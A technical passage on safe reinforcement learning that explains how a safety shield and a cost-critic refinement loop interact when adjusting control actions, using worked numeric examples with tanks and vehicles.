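In the example with two controls, suppose a1 + a2 ≤ 0.4 is the verified constraint. A small critic error makes the loop end at (0.5, -0.05), which exceeds the limit by 0.05. The shield lowers each control by 0.025 and executes (0.475, -0.075), which has a reward of -0.326. Without refinement, the shield's action would have a reward of -0.52.

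If the order is reversed, the shield runs first and produces (0.6, -0.2). If the cost critic's estimate for this action is too high, the loop starts with a reward step. With a step size of 0.05, that step moves the action to (0.64, -0.02), which sums to 0.62. The cost step may not fully reverse this change, and no later component checks the result.

If the shield can supply its full set of allowed actions, and the set is convex, the refinement loop can project the action onto this set after each step instead of only clipping it to the action box. Starting from (0.6, -0.2), two reward steps of size 0.05 with this projection raise the reward from -0.52 to -0.34 without breaking the constraint. The final shield should still check the action in case the refinement code has a bug.

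The shield needs its own reserved computing time. If refinement is late, the shield should test the nominal action instead. It must also track the executed actions. The tank's shield, for example, must record when the valve last switched, rather than when the policy last commanded a switch.

The shield enforces the cost limit d only if its specification includes that limit. If it brakes hard to avoid a collision, for example, it can raise the cost from a vehicle behind. The final tests should therefore measure total cost with both components running, and the critics should learn from drives with the shield on.

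A shield that uses the same cost critic as the refinement loop adds little protection, because both can let an unsafe action through when the critic underestimates its cost. A shield based on the car's stopping distance does not share the critic's errors, although the shield and the critic can still both be inaccurate for a car with weak brakes if they rely on the same simulator.

Engineers should also compare how often the shield intervenes with and without refinement. If it intervenes more often with refinement, the cost critic is probably accepting actions that the shield blocks. Engineers can use the logged states to find where this happens and add those states to the critic's training data.
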